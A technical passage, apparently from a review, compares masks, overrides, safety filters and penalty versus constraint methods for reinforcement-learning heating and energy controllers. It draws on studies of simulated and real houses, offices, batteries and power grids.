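A mask is closely related to a penalty. In *VAM* (2026), a study of chess, a forbidden move incurs a fixed penalty and ends the attempt. A finite penalty discourages the move but still allows it. As the penalty grows without limit, the best policy gives the move zero probability, which a mask does directly. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) argues that a learner should not treat permission as part of the reward, because permission is certain while rewards are noisy, and mixing the two makes permission harder to learn. The paper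 also cites a 2020 result by Huang and Ontañón that policy gradient methods still converge with a mask.

In *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025), a controller could switch off an electrical load only a limited number of times, for legal reasons. A mask allowed it to do so only when forecast consumption was above a threshold. The controller learned an effective policy with this mask, but a million steps of training without it produced none at any noise level tested. Because the mask encoded advice about timing rather than a safety limit, the result supports using masks to aid training but does not show whether they are reliable as protection.

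### Overrides and their margins

An override leaves the policy alone until a measurement crosses a trigger, and then applies a fixed action. The rule from the first section, which forces full power below 20.2 °C, is an override. It contains no explicit model of the room, but the choice of trigger implies one, because the margin has to cover how far the room can cool before the heat arrives:

margin = (20 − T_out) × (e^(h/40) − 1)

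where h is the longest time in hours between a reading just above the trigger and the arrival of heat.

| Time before heat arrives | Margin at 0 °C outdoors | Margin at −10 °C outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| One 15-minute step | 0.125 K | 0.19 K |
| One step plus a two-hour delay | 1.2 K | 1.7 K |

The two-hour delay is plausible for floor heating and accounts for about 1 K of the margin at 0 °C. A thermometer that reads 0.2 K too high adds another 0.2 K in every case.

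A long delay also makes the room overshoot. If the policy always proposes "off" and the override does all the heating, the heat pump is still delivering heat to the room two hours after the override ends. The temperature swings between about 20 and 22.2 °C and averages 1.1 K above the limit. This takes about 1.3 kWh (5%) more electricity a day than holding 20 °C.

Overrides have worked in real homes. *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning* (Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-week experiment by Gokhale and colleagues in eight homes, where a conventional controller overrode learned actions that could have made the rooms uncomfortable. Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues nevertheless consider simple overruling mechanisms highly invasive. In the example, the override is invasive because it applies 6 kW at 20.05 °C when 1.8 kW would be enough.

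### Safety filters

A safety filter makes the smallest correction that keeps the system within its limits. If the policy proposes an action a, the filter finds the action u that solves

minimise ‖u − a‖²

subject to T_next = f(T, u, weather), T_next in the safe set, and u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max

where f is a model of the building. Engineers call this a projection onto the safe set of actions. The example room has only one action, so the answer is whichever is larger, the proposal or the minimum heat. At 20.05 °C the filter raises a proposal of 0 kW to 1.8 kW and lets a proposal of 2.5 kW through unchanged. In a building where several rooms share a heat pump, the filter needs a numerical optimiser at every step.

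Two papers from 2018 are the usual starting points for this work. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues use a safety rule written in formal logic and a simplified model of the environment to compute which actions can never lead to a breach. Their shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe action after the learner chooses it. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues introduced the safety layer for continuous actions. They fit a linear model of how an action changes each safety-related measurement, then use a formula to calculate the smallest correction to the action. In *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning*, Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff (2022) chose projection because methods based on formal logic suit only discrete states and actions.

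Su and colleagues list projection, shielding and safety layers among the methods that can guarantee a controller stays within a hard limit. They add that the guarantee may fail if the real system differs from its model.

A modelling error matters more when the delay is longer. Suppose the example room loses 180 W/K instead of the 150 W/K in the model. A filter without delay measures the temperature every 15 minutes and raises its minimum as the room cools, so the room settles only 0.025 K below the limit. With a two-hour delay, the filter acts on a prediction that is wrong by about 0.2 K, and the room settles that far below the limit.

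### Looking far enough ahead

A mask or filter that checks only the next step never makes the controller preheat. In the room with a lower limit of 17 °C at night and 20 °C from 07:00, the mask allows "off" whenever the next temperature will be at least 17 °C, so the room can stay near 17 °C all night. At 06:45 the next temperature must be at least 20 °C, but even full power would bring the room only to 17.1 °C, so the mask removes every setting.

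At full power the warm-up takes 5.6 hours. The designer can build this into the restriction by working backwards from 07:00 to calculate, for each earlier time, the lowest temperature from which full power still reaches 20 °C.

| Time | Comfort limit | Lowest temperature that still allows 20 °C at 07:00 |
|---|---|---|
| 01:25 | 17 °C | 17.0 °C |
| 03:00 | 17 °C | 17.9 °C |
| 05:00 | 17 °C | 19.0 °C |
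| 06:00 | 17 °C | 19.5 °C |
| 06:45 | 17 °C | 19.9 °C |

If the mask checks the next step against the last column, the controller will preheat on time, even though the check still extends only 15 minutes ahead. Eichelbeck and colleagues work backward in the same way to calculate safe sets for batteries. But the values in the column depend on the weather. At −10 °C outdoors, the same warm-up takes 10.5 hours and has to start at about 20:30 the evening before.

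The alternative is a filter that plans several steps ahead. Chen, Donti and colleagues tested one, called PROF, in *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization* (2021). They used a simulated 600 m² university space in Pittsburgh with water-based radiant heating. PROF adjusts a three-hour plan as little as needed to keep predicted temperatures within the comfort band, using a linear model with a typical error of 0.14 °C. The researchers first trained the policy to imitate a conventional controller that began heating only when people arrived. With the filter, the controller preheated the building from the start, although the policy had never seen an example of preheating.

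On some cold mornings the room was still below the band, because three hours at full heat were not enough. The same would happen in the example room if it were at 17 °C when a three-hour filter first took account of the 07:00 limit, because full power would bring it to only 18.7 °C by then.

The one-step mask lacks what control engineers call recursive feasibility. A filter has this property if, after any action it allows, at least one action is allowed at the next step. With the one-step mask, a controller can take only allowed actions all night and still reach a step where no action is allowed.

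One way to guarantee recursive feasibility is to restrict the system to a robust controlled-invariant set, which is a set of states where some policy can keep the system forever, whatever disturbances occur within an assumed range. The filter allows only actions that keep the system in the set. For a constant lower limit of 20 °C and outdoor temperatures down to −20 °C, every room temperature from 20 °C up to a suitable maximum belongs to such a set. *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems* (Tabas and Zhang, 2021) applies this method to an electricity grid.

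No such set exists if the outdoor temperature can stay at −25 °C indefinitely, because full power then holds the room at only 15 °C, whatever filter is used. If the cold lasts only eight hours, full power keeps the room above 20 °C as long as it starts at 21.1 °C or warmer. A 24-hour cold spell would require a starting temperature of 24.1 °C, which exceeds the upper limit of 24 °C in the BOPTEST house.

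The designer has to specify what the controller does when no action satisfies the constraints, because an optimiser that finds no solution may return nothing. If the room is too cold, the obvious choice is full heating power, which keeps the temperature as close as possible to the lower comfort limit.

### Backup controllers

A backup controller takes over completely when the learned one can no longer be trusted, for example because the temperature is outside the range seen in training, a sensor reading is missing or the filter's optimiser has failed. In a building, the existing thermostat is the natural backup.

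The backup must take over while it can still keep the room within comfort limits. A thermostat that starts heating at 20 °C in a room with a two-hour delay lets the temperature fall to about 19 °C, even if it works perfectly. The trigger therefore needs the same margins as an override. Returning control to the policy only once the room is clearly warmer than the trigger temperature also helps keep the two controllers from repeatedly switching the heat pump on and off.

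In 2023, Ceusters and colleagues published OptLayerPolicy, a method that combines a filter with a backup policy. It applies the allowed action nearest to the proposed one if the two are close, and otherwise switches to a simple policy known to be safe. They reasoned that a proposal far outside the limits is probably a poor choice, and that moving it to the nearest allowed action won't make it a good one. They tested the method on a simulated energy system, where the limits concerned energy supply rather than room temperature, and refined the constraint equations as data came in.

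A filter can also use the backup to decide which actions to allow. The predictive safety filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) allows an action only if a safe plan exists from the state that action leads to. The controller stores the latest valid plan and follows it if the next calculation fails.

### Training with the restriction in place

A designer can add a filter when the controller is installed or run it throughout training. Training with the filter lets the policy learn what the filter will do. Chen, Donti and colleagues compared three versions of their controller on the same winter. All three used the projection when choosing actions.

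| Version | Heating demand relative to the first | Predicted share of people dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy, no further training | 100% | 8.6% |
| Further training that ignores the projection | 95% | 9.2% |
| Further training through the projection | 88% | 9.7% |

Part of the saving came from the last version keeping the temperature near the lower end of the band. The figures for the trained versions are averages over five runs. Demand varied by about 6% between runs, so the 7-point gap between these versions is suggestive but not conclusive.

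When a controller is trained with a filter, the software can store either the action the policy proposed or the one the filter applied. Suppose the room is at 20.05 °C, the policy proposes "off" and the filter applies 1.8 kW. If the software stores "off", the critic learns that "off" keeps the room warm, which is true only while the filter is running. If it stores 1.8 kW, the critic learns the real effect of that much heat but learns nothing about "off" and may overrate it.

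Whether to store the proposed action or the filtered one depends partly on the algorithm. DDPG and SAC can learn from actions that came from another source, so they can use either. PPO compares how likely the old and new policies are to choose an action, so it needs the action the policy itself chose. The usual solution with PPO is to store the proposed action and treat the filter as part of the building. Alshiekh and colleagues also describe recording the unsafe proposal separately, with a penalty.

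Projection creates a dead zone, as clipping does. At 20.05 °C, every proposal between 0 and 1.8 kW is corrected to 1.8 kW. Chen, Donti and colleagues add a training term that pulls the proposal towards the corrected action. Tabas and Zhang avoid the dead zone by mapping the network's output range onto the allowed settings. In the example room, the lowest output would mean 1.8 kW and the highest 6 kW, so every change in output would change the heating. Their formula also needs no optimiser while the controller is running.

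Many designers subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes. Eichelbeck and colleagues make the penalty proportional to the size of the correction. Ruddick and colleagues subtract a flat €1 whenever they expect the controller's original proposal to break a limit. That is more than 20 times the average electricity cost of a 15-minute step in their experiment.

The penalty on corrections is easier to set than a comfort penalty. Proposing less than 1.8 kW saves no electricity, because the heat pump delivers 1.8 kW regardless. In principle, any positive penalty proportional to the correction is therefore enough to make the policy propose an allowed action. A very large penalty can be a problem, though, because a policy that still chooses partly at random will stay well above the minimum to avoid corrections.

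Without such a penalty, the policy can learn to rely on the filter. In steady weather, a policy that always proposes "off" earns as much reward as one that holds 20 °C, because the filter supplies the missing heat. The two controllers look identical until the filter fails, and then the one that always proposes "off" leaves the room unheated. A designer can detect this reliance by recording how often and how strongly the filter intervenes, and by running the policy in simulation with the filter off. A policy that has to be safe without a filter needs other evidence, such as the post-training certificate that Ziadi and colleagues develop.

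### Evidence from batteries and power grids

The clearest comparisons with and without a filter concern electrical limits rather than comfort. Eichelbeck and colleagues simulated a household with solar panels and two batteries, which always had to hold enough energy to run the house for an hour if the grid connection failed. They trained one PPO controller with a filter that enforced this reserve and another with a penalty for falling short of it. Both had a basic filter for the equipment's physical limits. The researchers then tested the first controller again with the reserve filter removed.

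| Controller, tested over 50 days | Largest shortfall in the reserve | Average daily operating cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with the filter | 0 kWh | 122.7 |
| Trained with the filter, tested without it | 0.40 kWh | 121.4 |
| Trained with a penalty | 0.67 kWh | 114.3 |

The first value is zero within the optimiser's numerical tolerance. The paper gives no unit for the cost, but it was about 7% higher with full compliance than with the penalty. The middle row shows how much the controller trained with the filter relied on it. Once the filter was removed, this controller stayed closer to the limit than the penalty-trained one but still broke it. Eichelbeck and colleagues conclude that training with the filter helps even when the filter is inactive later. The smaller shortfall supports this, although the table compares only one controller of each kind. The filter took at most 0.23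 seconds per one-minute step, so computing time would not be an obstacle in a building where the controller acts every 15 minutes.

Tabas and Zhang simulated a small power grid with three generators and required each generator's rotor angle to stay within 0.1 radians of its normal value. A DDPG policy trained with a penalty broke the limit early in training and kept to it by the end, but broke it again in testing under new random disturbances. Their restricted policy stayed within the limit in the same test.

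The test is a single example, so it doesn't measure how often the penalty fails. It does show that having no violations at the end of training doesn't prove a controller is safe, because training covers only some of the disturbances that can occur. The restricted policy's guarantee holds only while disturbances stay within the range assumed in the design.

Ruddick and colleagues tested OptLayerPolicy on real equipment. They built the electrical systems of four houses, each with a battery, solar panels and simulated car charging, and limited the power exchanged with the grid to 9.2 kW. They rotated four kinds of controller through the houses over 48 days. The controllers chose new settings every 15 minutes, and the safety layer checked and corrected them every 5 seconds.

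| Controller, all with the safety layer | Energy above the grid limit | Electricity cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 593.9 Wh | €216.1 |
| Simple rules | 408.4 Wh | €171.7 |
| MPC | 295.5 Wh | €172.8 |
| Decision trees | 27.1 Wh | €171.7 |

The excesses are tiny next to the hundreds of kilowatt-hours each controller drew from the grid, but they show that a filter described as enforcing hard constraints did not fully enforce them. The learned controller was still exploring, which explains much of its higher cost. Every controller had the safety layer, so the experiment can't show how much worse they would have done without it.

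Most of the failures came from constraint equations that wrongly assumed a nearly empty battery could still deliver power. One battery suddenly lost 500 W at 10% charge, and another would not discharge again until it had recharged above 10%. The manufacturers' documents mentioned neither behaviour. Measurements from different devices also arrived at slightly different times. The optimiser itself failed in about one run in 3,000, for no clear reason.

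The main circuit breaker blew during the experiment because the safety layer limited active power, while the breaker responds to apparent power, which also includes the reactive power drawn by some equipment. The researchers corrected the equations halfway through the experiment. A comfort filter can also limit the wrong quantity if it constrains air temperature in a room where cold walls are making the occupants cold.

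### Studies in buildings

Few building studies compare a mask or filter with a penalty for the same comfort limit. The PROF experiment comes closest. Chen, Donti and colleagues compared their controller with two earlier ones that had been trained with comfort penalties on the same simulated building. PROF used 4% less heat than the better of the two, but that gap is smaller than the variation between its own five runs, and the controllers also differed in design. Average predicted dissatisfaction was almost the same, at 9.7 and 9.6%, but its standard deviation was only 3.7 percentage points with PROF, compared with 6.4, as one would expect from a filter that prevents cold mornings.

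More recent studies mostly restrict something other than room temperature. *A Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning Framework for HVAC Optimization* (Hedayat, Ziarati and Manganelli, 2025) limited zone setpoints to between 20 and 24 °C and restricted how fast each setting could change. Comfort remained a penalty in the reward. In simulation, the restricted DDPG controller cut electricity use by 34.7% compared with simple rules, 16.1 percentage points more than ordinary DDPG, and kept PMV within ±0.5 for 98.3% of occupied time. But its training included extra terms for comfort and physical consistency, so these results can't be attributed to the restriction alone. The reported 98.6% reduction in constraint violations covers physical and equipment limits, not cold rooms.

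Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility*, used a filter to make a heating controller comply with the grid operator's requests to use less energy. Their DDPG controller heated a bedroom in a simulation based on data from a Swiss research apartment. A request could be, for example, to use 30% less energy than usual for up to ten hours. The filter divides the remaining energy budget by the remaining time and limits the heating valve to roughly that rate, with a looser limit early in the period than at the end.

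This filter needs no thermal model, because energy use follows directly from the valve position. A temperature limit offers no such shortcut.

| Controller, one month | Discomfort | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, no grid requests | 75.6 K h | 68.0 kWh |
| Learned, penalty for missing requests | 100.6 K h | 63.7 kWh |
| Learned, same penalty plus filter | 103.6 K h | 69.0 kWh |

The controller missed some of the requests with only the penalty but met them all with the filter, which increased discomfort by 3% and energy use by 8%. This is a direct comparison of a penalty with a filter for enforcing an energy limit. The filter worsened comfort rather than protecting it, because it enforced requests that themselves increased discomfort by a third.

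A designer who wants to guarantee both limits has to check that they are compatible. Holding the example room at 20 °C for ten hours takes 30 kWh of heat when it is 0 °C outside, and a request to use 30% less leaves 21 kWh. The room can then stay at or above 20 °C only if it starts the period at 21.6 °C or warmer. The designer has to decide in advance which of the two filters to relax if the request arrives too late to preheat the room.

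## Choosing between a penalty and a constraint: comparisons on the same building

To find out whether a penalty or a constraint works better, researchers have to test both on the same building with everything else as equal as possible, and few have done so. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 studies that found 68 reward structures with weights chosen by trial, and note that most studies report only one weight. Their own experiment on a heated house and another on a cooled office allow a closer comparison.

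### A heated house at twelve penalty weights

Liebeskind and colleagues used the BOPTEST heat-pump house in Brussels, which has floor heating and no cooling. They ran MPC, SAC and DDPG with a linear comfort penalty at twelve weights from 0.02 to 2, then a constrained version of each. For SAC and DDPG, they used Lagrangian versions with a discomfort limit of zero. For MPC, they used a penalty weight of 1,000, high enough to make the penalty exact.

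The comfort band was centred on 22.5 °C. Its width varied between episodes, from 1 to 6 K in occupied hours and from 6 to 20 K otherwise. The researchers tuned the training settings separately for each algorithm and weight, with 128 trials per search, and trained each final learner with five random seeds. They report averages over three two-week test periods that they did not use for tuning.

The weights are easier to interpret in kWh. The reward measures electricity use relative to a reference of 0.5 kWh per square metre a day. In this 192 m² house, a weight of 1 therefore makes one kelvin-hour of discomfort count as much as 4 kWh of electricity. The twelve weights range from 0.08 to 8 kWh per kelvin-hour.

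At low weights, the best policy was to leave the heating off, which caused 2,390 K h of discomfort in two weeks, an average of 7.1 K outside the band. The MPC began to heat at a weight between 0.07 and 0.11, and the learners began at lower weights. Energy use and discomfort changed most between weights of about 0.05 and 0.4, equivalent to 0.2 and 1.6 kWh per kelvin-hour. As the weight rose from 0.375 to 2, the learners' energy use rose by only 5% and 9%, while their discomfort fell to about a seventh. At weights of 0.866 and above, all the weighted controllers caused less discomfort than the house's built-in controller.

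| Controller | Electricity, kWh/m² | Discomfort, K h |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in controller | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC, weight 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| SAC, weight 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| DDPG, weight 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| SAC, weight 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |
| DDPG, weight 100 | 2.83 | 5.2 |
| MPC, constrained | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC, constrained | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG, constrained | 2.76 | 12.7 |

The constrained MPC used 7% more electricity than the MPC at weight 2 and caused 33% less discomfort. Constrained SAC used 33% more electricity and caused 43% less discomfort, while constrained DDPG used 30% more and caused 11% less. DDPG's reduction in discomfort may be due to chance, since it was 1.6 K h and the standard deviation between seeds was about 6 K h. All the constrained controllers still let the temperature leave the comfort band at times.

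This extra comfort took a lot of electricity. For the whole house, the constraint used about 13 kWh more with MPC, 25 kWh more with SAC and 75 kWh more with DDPG for each kelvin-hour it avoided. At weight 2, the house used about 30 kWh a day.

### Why the constraint acted like a very large weight

Liebeskind and colleagues conclude that the constraint behaved like a penalty with a very large weight. The evidence is strong for MPC, where the theory of exact penalties predicts this result and raising the weight from 100 to 1,000 changed energy use by only 0.7%.

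For the learners, the conclusion depends on two design choices. The discomfort limit was zero, which was unattainable, so the multiplier rose to its ceiling in all ten runs. That ceiling was 100, fifty times the largest weight in the sweep.

The constrained learners probably spent most of their training with the multiplier at its ceiling of 100. If the multiplier changes at every training update, the published step size and violations imply that SAC's reached 100 within about 8,000 of 1.2 million updates, and DDPG's within about 400,000. After that, each learner trained with a fixed penalty. The figure of about 30% more energy is therefore specific to a ceiling of 100, as the researchers acknowledge. A ceiling of 2 would probably have given results close to those with a fixed penalty weight of 2.

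They also trained ordinary SAC and DDPG at a weight of 100 to test this explanation. Both learners' energy use was closer to that of the constrained learners than it had been at weight 2, which supports it. The comfort results fit less well, because DDPG at weight 100 caused less than half the discomfort of constrained DDPG and used only 2.5% more electricity.

The search for training settings may explain this difference. For the constrained learners, the researchers looked for the lowest energy use among settings that caused no more discomfort than the built-in controller's 59.1 K h, so cutting discomfort from 13 K h to 5 K h did not improve a setting's rank. For the learners at weight 100, every kelvin-hour of discomfort counted heavily against a setting.

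A limit above zero could have let the multiplier settle, although the researchers note that this would be a different requirement. A suitable limit would also have been hard to choose for SAC. At the end of training, its discomfort critic predicted the equivalent of 52 to 68 K h over two weeks, if spread evenly, while the tests measured 7.5 K h. Training episodes that started cold may account for part of the gap. Even with a limit of 20 K h, predictions this high would have pushed the multiplier to its ceiling.

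Liebeskind and colleagues also found that the choice of algorithm mattered less than the weight or the constraint. At weight 2, the three algorithms' energy use differed by at most 2%, but the two learners, SAC and DDPG, caused twice as much discomfort as the MPC. The algorithm mattered more in cold weather. In the two cold test periods, the MPC's range of trade-offs matched or beat 9 of SAC's 16 results and 13 of DDPG's on both energy and comfort. SAC's range did the same for only 1 of the MPC's 16 results, and DDPG's for none. In the mildest period, SAC did better than the MPC.

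The MPC had exact forecasts of the heat from the occupants and estimates of the wall and floor temperatures, which gave it an advantage over the learners, who had neither. The experiment also covers only one house in one climate, so the useful range of weights may differ elsewhere.

### A cooled office with two electricity prices

In *Building Demand Response Control Through Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear Policies*, Sanchez and Cai (2025) simulated a 100 m² office in Indiana, using a thermal model based on measurements from the real building. Electricity cost 22.2 cents per kWh from noon to 18:00 and 7.7 cents at other times. A good controller therefore cools the room before noon and lets it warm up during the afternoon. The comfort band was 21.5 to 23.5 °C from 09:00 to 18:00 and a degree wider on each side at other times.

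The learned controllers chose one of 17 temperature setpoints every 15 minutes. PPO had a linear penalty with a weight of 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10, while CPO had a limit on total discomfort. Each learner trained on two years of simulated data. Sanchez and Cai also trained a version of CPO whose policy and critics were linear formulas instead of neural networks.

They compared the learners with two MPCs that had a perfect model of the office. One minimised energy use at each step, and the other minimised the electricity bill over the next 24 hours. The table covers 30 days and gives savings relative to the first MPC. One °C-step is one degree outside the band for 15 minutes, or 0.25 K h.

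| Controller | Electricity, kWh | Bill saving | Discomfort, °C-steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC, lowest energy | 184.1 | 0% | 0 |
| MPC, lowest bill | 192.7 | 22.5% | 0 |
| PPO, weight 0.01 | 185.2 | 26.2% | 155.4 |
| PPO, weight 0.1 | 190.2 | 25.9% | 121.4 |
| PPO, weight 1 | 204.9 | 9.0% | 5.5 |
| PPO, weight 10 | 217.0 | 8.4% | 0.36 |
| CPO | 220.2 | 12.3% | 4.2 |
| Linear CPO | 240.1 | 16.1% | 1.3 |

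With PPO, low penalty weights saved money by letting the office get too warm, and high weights gave up most of the savings. A finer sweep of ten weights between 0.1 and 1, with ten seeds each, showed the same pattern. PPO saved more than CPO at weights up to 0.4, but it caused at least 30 °C-steps of discomfort, about seven times as much as CPO. Sanchez and Cai conclude that constrained learning is better.

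These results show that PPO trained poorly, but they don't show that the penalty was a poor objective. CPO had a lower bill and less discomfort than PPO at weight 1, so CPO's policy would have scored higher under PPO's own reward, at least before discounting. The MPC with the lowest bill would have scored higher still. One possible reason PPO missed these policies is that a large comfort penalty hid the small savings from cooling early, whereas CPO estimates costs and discomfort separately.

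Sanchez and Cai did not test a linear PPO, so part of linear CPO's advantage may come from the linear policy rather than the constraint. PPO at weight 1 saved 9.0%, switching to CPO added 3.3 percentage points, and switching to a linear policy added another 3.8. With about 200 inputs and 17 possible actions, a linear policy has roughly 3,400 parameters to fit, compared with 18,000 for the neural network, and two years of data contain only about 70,000 steps.

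The results also varied between training runs. Ordinary CPO saved 20.3% in one of its best runs and 11.1% in one of its worst. In an earlier version of the study, which used shorter forecasts and longer training episodes, Sanchez and Cai reported that CPO saved 22.7% with 12 °C-steps of discomfort, and that PPO at weight 0.01 saved 36.3% with 451 °C-steps. Low penalties caused far more discomfort than CPO in both versions, but the size of CPO's saving is uncertain.

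These savings are in money, not energy. Linear CPO used 30% more electricity than the MPC that minimised energy use, because it cooled the office more during the hours when electricity was cheap. A designer who wants to reduce energy use would reject it.

Sanchez and Cai also tested CPO with discomfort limits from 0 to 5. Training became unstable as the limit approached zero. Approximation errors then pushed CPO over the limit, so its updates reduced discomfort without lowering the bill. A limit of 0.1 was enough to avoid this. Both MPCs achieved zero discomfort in the office, so a limit that a controller can meet may still be too strict for training.

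### Where the results agree and conflict

In both buildings, low penalty weights led to poor comfort, while the highest weights improved comfort only slightly and greatly raised energy use or cost. A constraint limit of zero caused problems in both, although for different reasons. The studies conflict on whether a constrained learner outperforms a penalized one. In the office, CPO beat PPO at weight 1 on both cost and comfort. In the house, constrained DDPG did only slightly better on comfort than DDPG at weight 2, despite using 30% more energy.

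In theory, a constraint on average discomfort can't achieve a better trade-off than a penalty with the right weight, so differences like these probably come from training. The house study gave each learner 17 times as many steps as the office study and tuned its settings at each weight, so it is better evidence about penalties and constraints themselves. The office study better shows what can happen when training is short.

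The heat-pump experiments by Zhang and colleagues conflict more sharply with the office results. In both of their buildings, CPO used several times as much electricity as SAC with a simple penalty. In the office, CPO could choose only from a list of setpoints, and a perfect thermostat carried out its choice. This setup may have prevented such extreme behavior. No constrained algorithm has done best in all these buildings.

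Chen and colleagues compared learners with and without an action restriction in the competition on simulated commercial buildings, which neither the house study nor the office study did. They trained PPO with a fixed penalty, a Lagrangian version of PPO, and PPO with a projection that kept each zone's predicted temperature within its comfort band. The table gives the average loss per step in thousandths, where lower is better.

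| PPO version | 50,000 steps | 400,000 steps | 1.2 million steps | 3 million steps | Comfort part at 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 92.3 | 49.9 | 48.7 | 47.1 | 21.2 |
| Lagrangian | 93.2 | 46.6 | 37.8 | 28.0 | 1.6 |
| Projection | 61.4 | 43.7 | 40.0 | 57.2 | 0.13 |

The projection kept the zones comfortable from the start, so training could focus on energy and carbon costs. After about 1.3 million steps, however, these costs began to rise. Chen and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect that PPO gave credit to the action it had proposed when the building had received a different one. The long runs used only two seeds, but costs rose with both. A designer who trains with a filter can guard against this by saving the policy at regular intervals and keeping the best one.

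The Lagrangian version eventually had the lowest loss, but its multiplier never settled. It reached 61 in one run and 50 in the other, because discomfort during training fell below the limit only when the simulated building was almost empty.

The findings from the three studies suggest four questions for a designer who has to choose a method.

### Can the controller always meet the limit?

The designer can also answer this question with the full-heating test used to set an average limit, provided the test covers the worst expected weather. If discomfort remains even at full heating, the designer can use a penalty or an average limit above zero.

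It helps to set separate limits for discomfort that the equipment can prevent and discomfort that it can't. The Brussels house had no cooling equipment, yet temperatures above the comfort band counted towards the same limit as temperatures below it. With separate limits, hot afternoons would not raise the penalty on cold mornings.

A strict comfort limit can work in model predictive control (MPC) if zero discomfort is possible. The office results show that a learner trained with constrained policy optimization (CPO) still needs a small allowance for discomfort.

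### Does the owner know what comfort is worth?

If an owner can put a price on discomfort, dividing it by the electricity price gives the penalty weight. Suppose the owner of the example room would pay 20 cents to avoid one kelvin-hour of discomfort, and electricity costs 30 cents per kWh. The weight is then 0.67 kWh per kelvin-hour, 13 times the steady threshold of 0.05. If the owner would pay only 1 cent, the weight falls below the threshold, and the best controller leaves the heating off. Meeting a constraint would then cost more than the comfort is worth to the owner.

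Chen and colleagues found the same boundary in their MPC experiments. The competition gives comfort a weight of 0.6, while the estimated threshold was 0.15. When they rescored the results with comfort weights below the threshold, a suitable penalty beat the strict limit, by 1.8% at a weight of 0.06 and 28% at 0.006. Above the threshold, the strict limit did as well as the best penalty and needed no tuning.

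A constraint is the better choice if the owner can name only an acceptable amount of discomfort and that limit is non-negotiable, as Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien argue in *Position* (2025), a paper on deep learning in general. A limit is easy to check and report, but with a penalty, someone can relax the requirement by lowering the weight and call it tuning. They also point out that finding the right weight can take many training runs, seven in their example of limiting the size of a neural network.

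The time those runs take matters less if the building has a fast simulator. Liebeskind and colleagues trained a learner in 10 to 13 minutes on one graphics processor, so training at all twelve weights would take little more than two hours once the other settings are fixed. The sweep also shows the owner how much each improvement in comfort costs, which may help in choosing a limit.

Penalty weights transfer poorly between buildings, though. The MPC weight that worked best on the competition's training buildings did 3.9% worse than the strict limit on 48 new buildings, and 11.6% worse in Phoenix. A weight ten times as high matched the strict limit on both sets. Shi and Jones cite a simulated home in which the trade-off between cost and discomfort changed with the season and the controller's model. A designer with many buildings should therefore specify the limit in kelvin-hours, or use a strict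 limit where MPC is available.

### Does one cold night matter?

A penalty or an average limit is suitable when only total discomfort matters. When a single violation could harm someone or damage something, the controller also needs a restriction on its actions, because none of the constrained learners in these studies could rule out a cold night.

A hard constraint can be looser than the comfort band. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) tested both methods in an occupied house, with a fixed rule that barred them from choosing setpoints below 17 °C. A designer can combine a wide limit like this with a penalty for smaller departures from the preferred temperature. The constraint then rarely takes effect, and the controller can still trade a little comfort for lower costs.

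### Is there a model to trust?

If a good model is available, MPC is the first choice. On the competition's hidden test buildings, the MPC with a strict limit scored 11.9 thousandths, compared with 35.4 for the best PPO version. Computing time is rarely an obstacle. The MPC in the Brussels house took about four seconds to compute each 15-minute step.

Sensor noise can reduce this advantage, as it did in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. The designer should therefore test the model on data it was not trained on and with realistic sensor errors, then convert its prediction error into a safety margin. In the example room, a margin of 0.5 K increases electricity use by about 0.6 kWh a day, or 2.5%.

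Without a model, the designer can't build a projection for room temperature, but a learned controller can still choose thermostat setpoints within a restricted range.

The table applies these questions to four possible owners of the example room, with electricity at 30 cents per kWh. An override at 17.25 °C keeps the room above 17 °C at outdoor temperatures down to −20 °C, as long as the heat arrives within one 15-minute step.

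| Owner's requirement | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Would pay 20 cents to avoid one kelvin-hour | Linear penalty of 0.67 kWh per K h |
| Accepts an average of 2 K h a day but can't name a price | Average constraint of 2 K h a day, or a sweep of penalty weights |
| Prefers 20 °C but must never have less than 17 °C | Penalty for temperatures below 20 °C, with an override at 17.25 °C |
| Must never have less than 20 °C and has a good model | MPC with a strict limit and a safety margin, plus extra heating for long spells below −20 °C |

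## Testing the controller before and after installation

A controller can have good average energy use and comfort over a winter and still fail on one night. Suppose two controllers each run the example room for 28 days at 0 °C outdoors, under an average limit of 2 K h a day. One holds about 19.92 °C throughout. The other holds 20 °C except on one evening, when it switches the heating off for 12 hours and then reheats the room at full power.

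| Over 28 days | Steady controller | Uneven controller |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 669 kWh | 669 kWh |
| Total discomfort | 55.6 K h | 55.6 K h |
| Time below 20 °C | 100% | 3% |
| Time below 19 °C | none | 17 hours |
| Worst 24 hours | 2.0 K h | 55.6 K h |
| Lowest temperature | 19.9 °C | 14.8 °C |

Both controllers meet the limit on the average, and they use the same amount of electricity because each kelvin-hour below 20 °C saves 0.05 kWh however cold the room gets. Before discounting, a linear penalty therefore gives them equal scores at any weight. The uneven controller even scores better on the share of time below 20 °C. An owner who would object to 14.8 °C needs a limit on the worst day or the lowest temperature as well as on the average. In their heat-pump study, Zhang and colleagues limited both the average and the largest deviation.

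### An acceptance test

The designer should test a frozen copy of the controller, with learning turned off, in weather not used for training or tuning. *One Agent per Zone* (2026), a study of multi-zone control, is a good example. It trained its learned controllers on a single New York weather year, then turned learning off for all the tests. The main test ran every controller on the same five noisy versions of that year, so differences in weather could not favor one of them. Two more years, from Arizona and Washington State, tested the controllers in unfamiliar climates.

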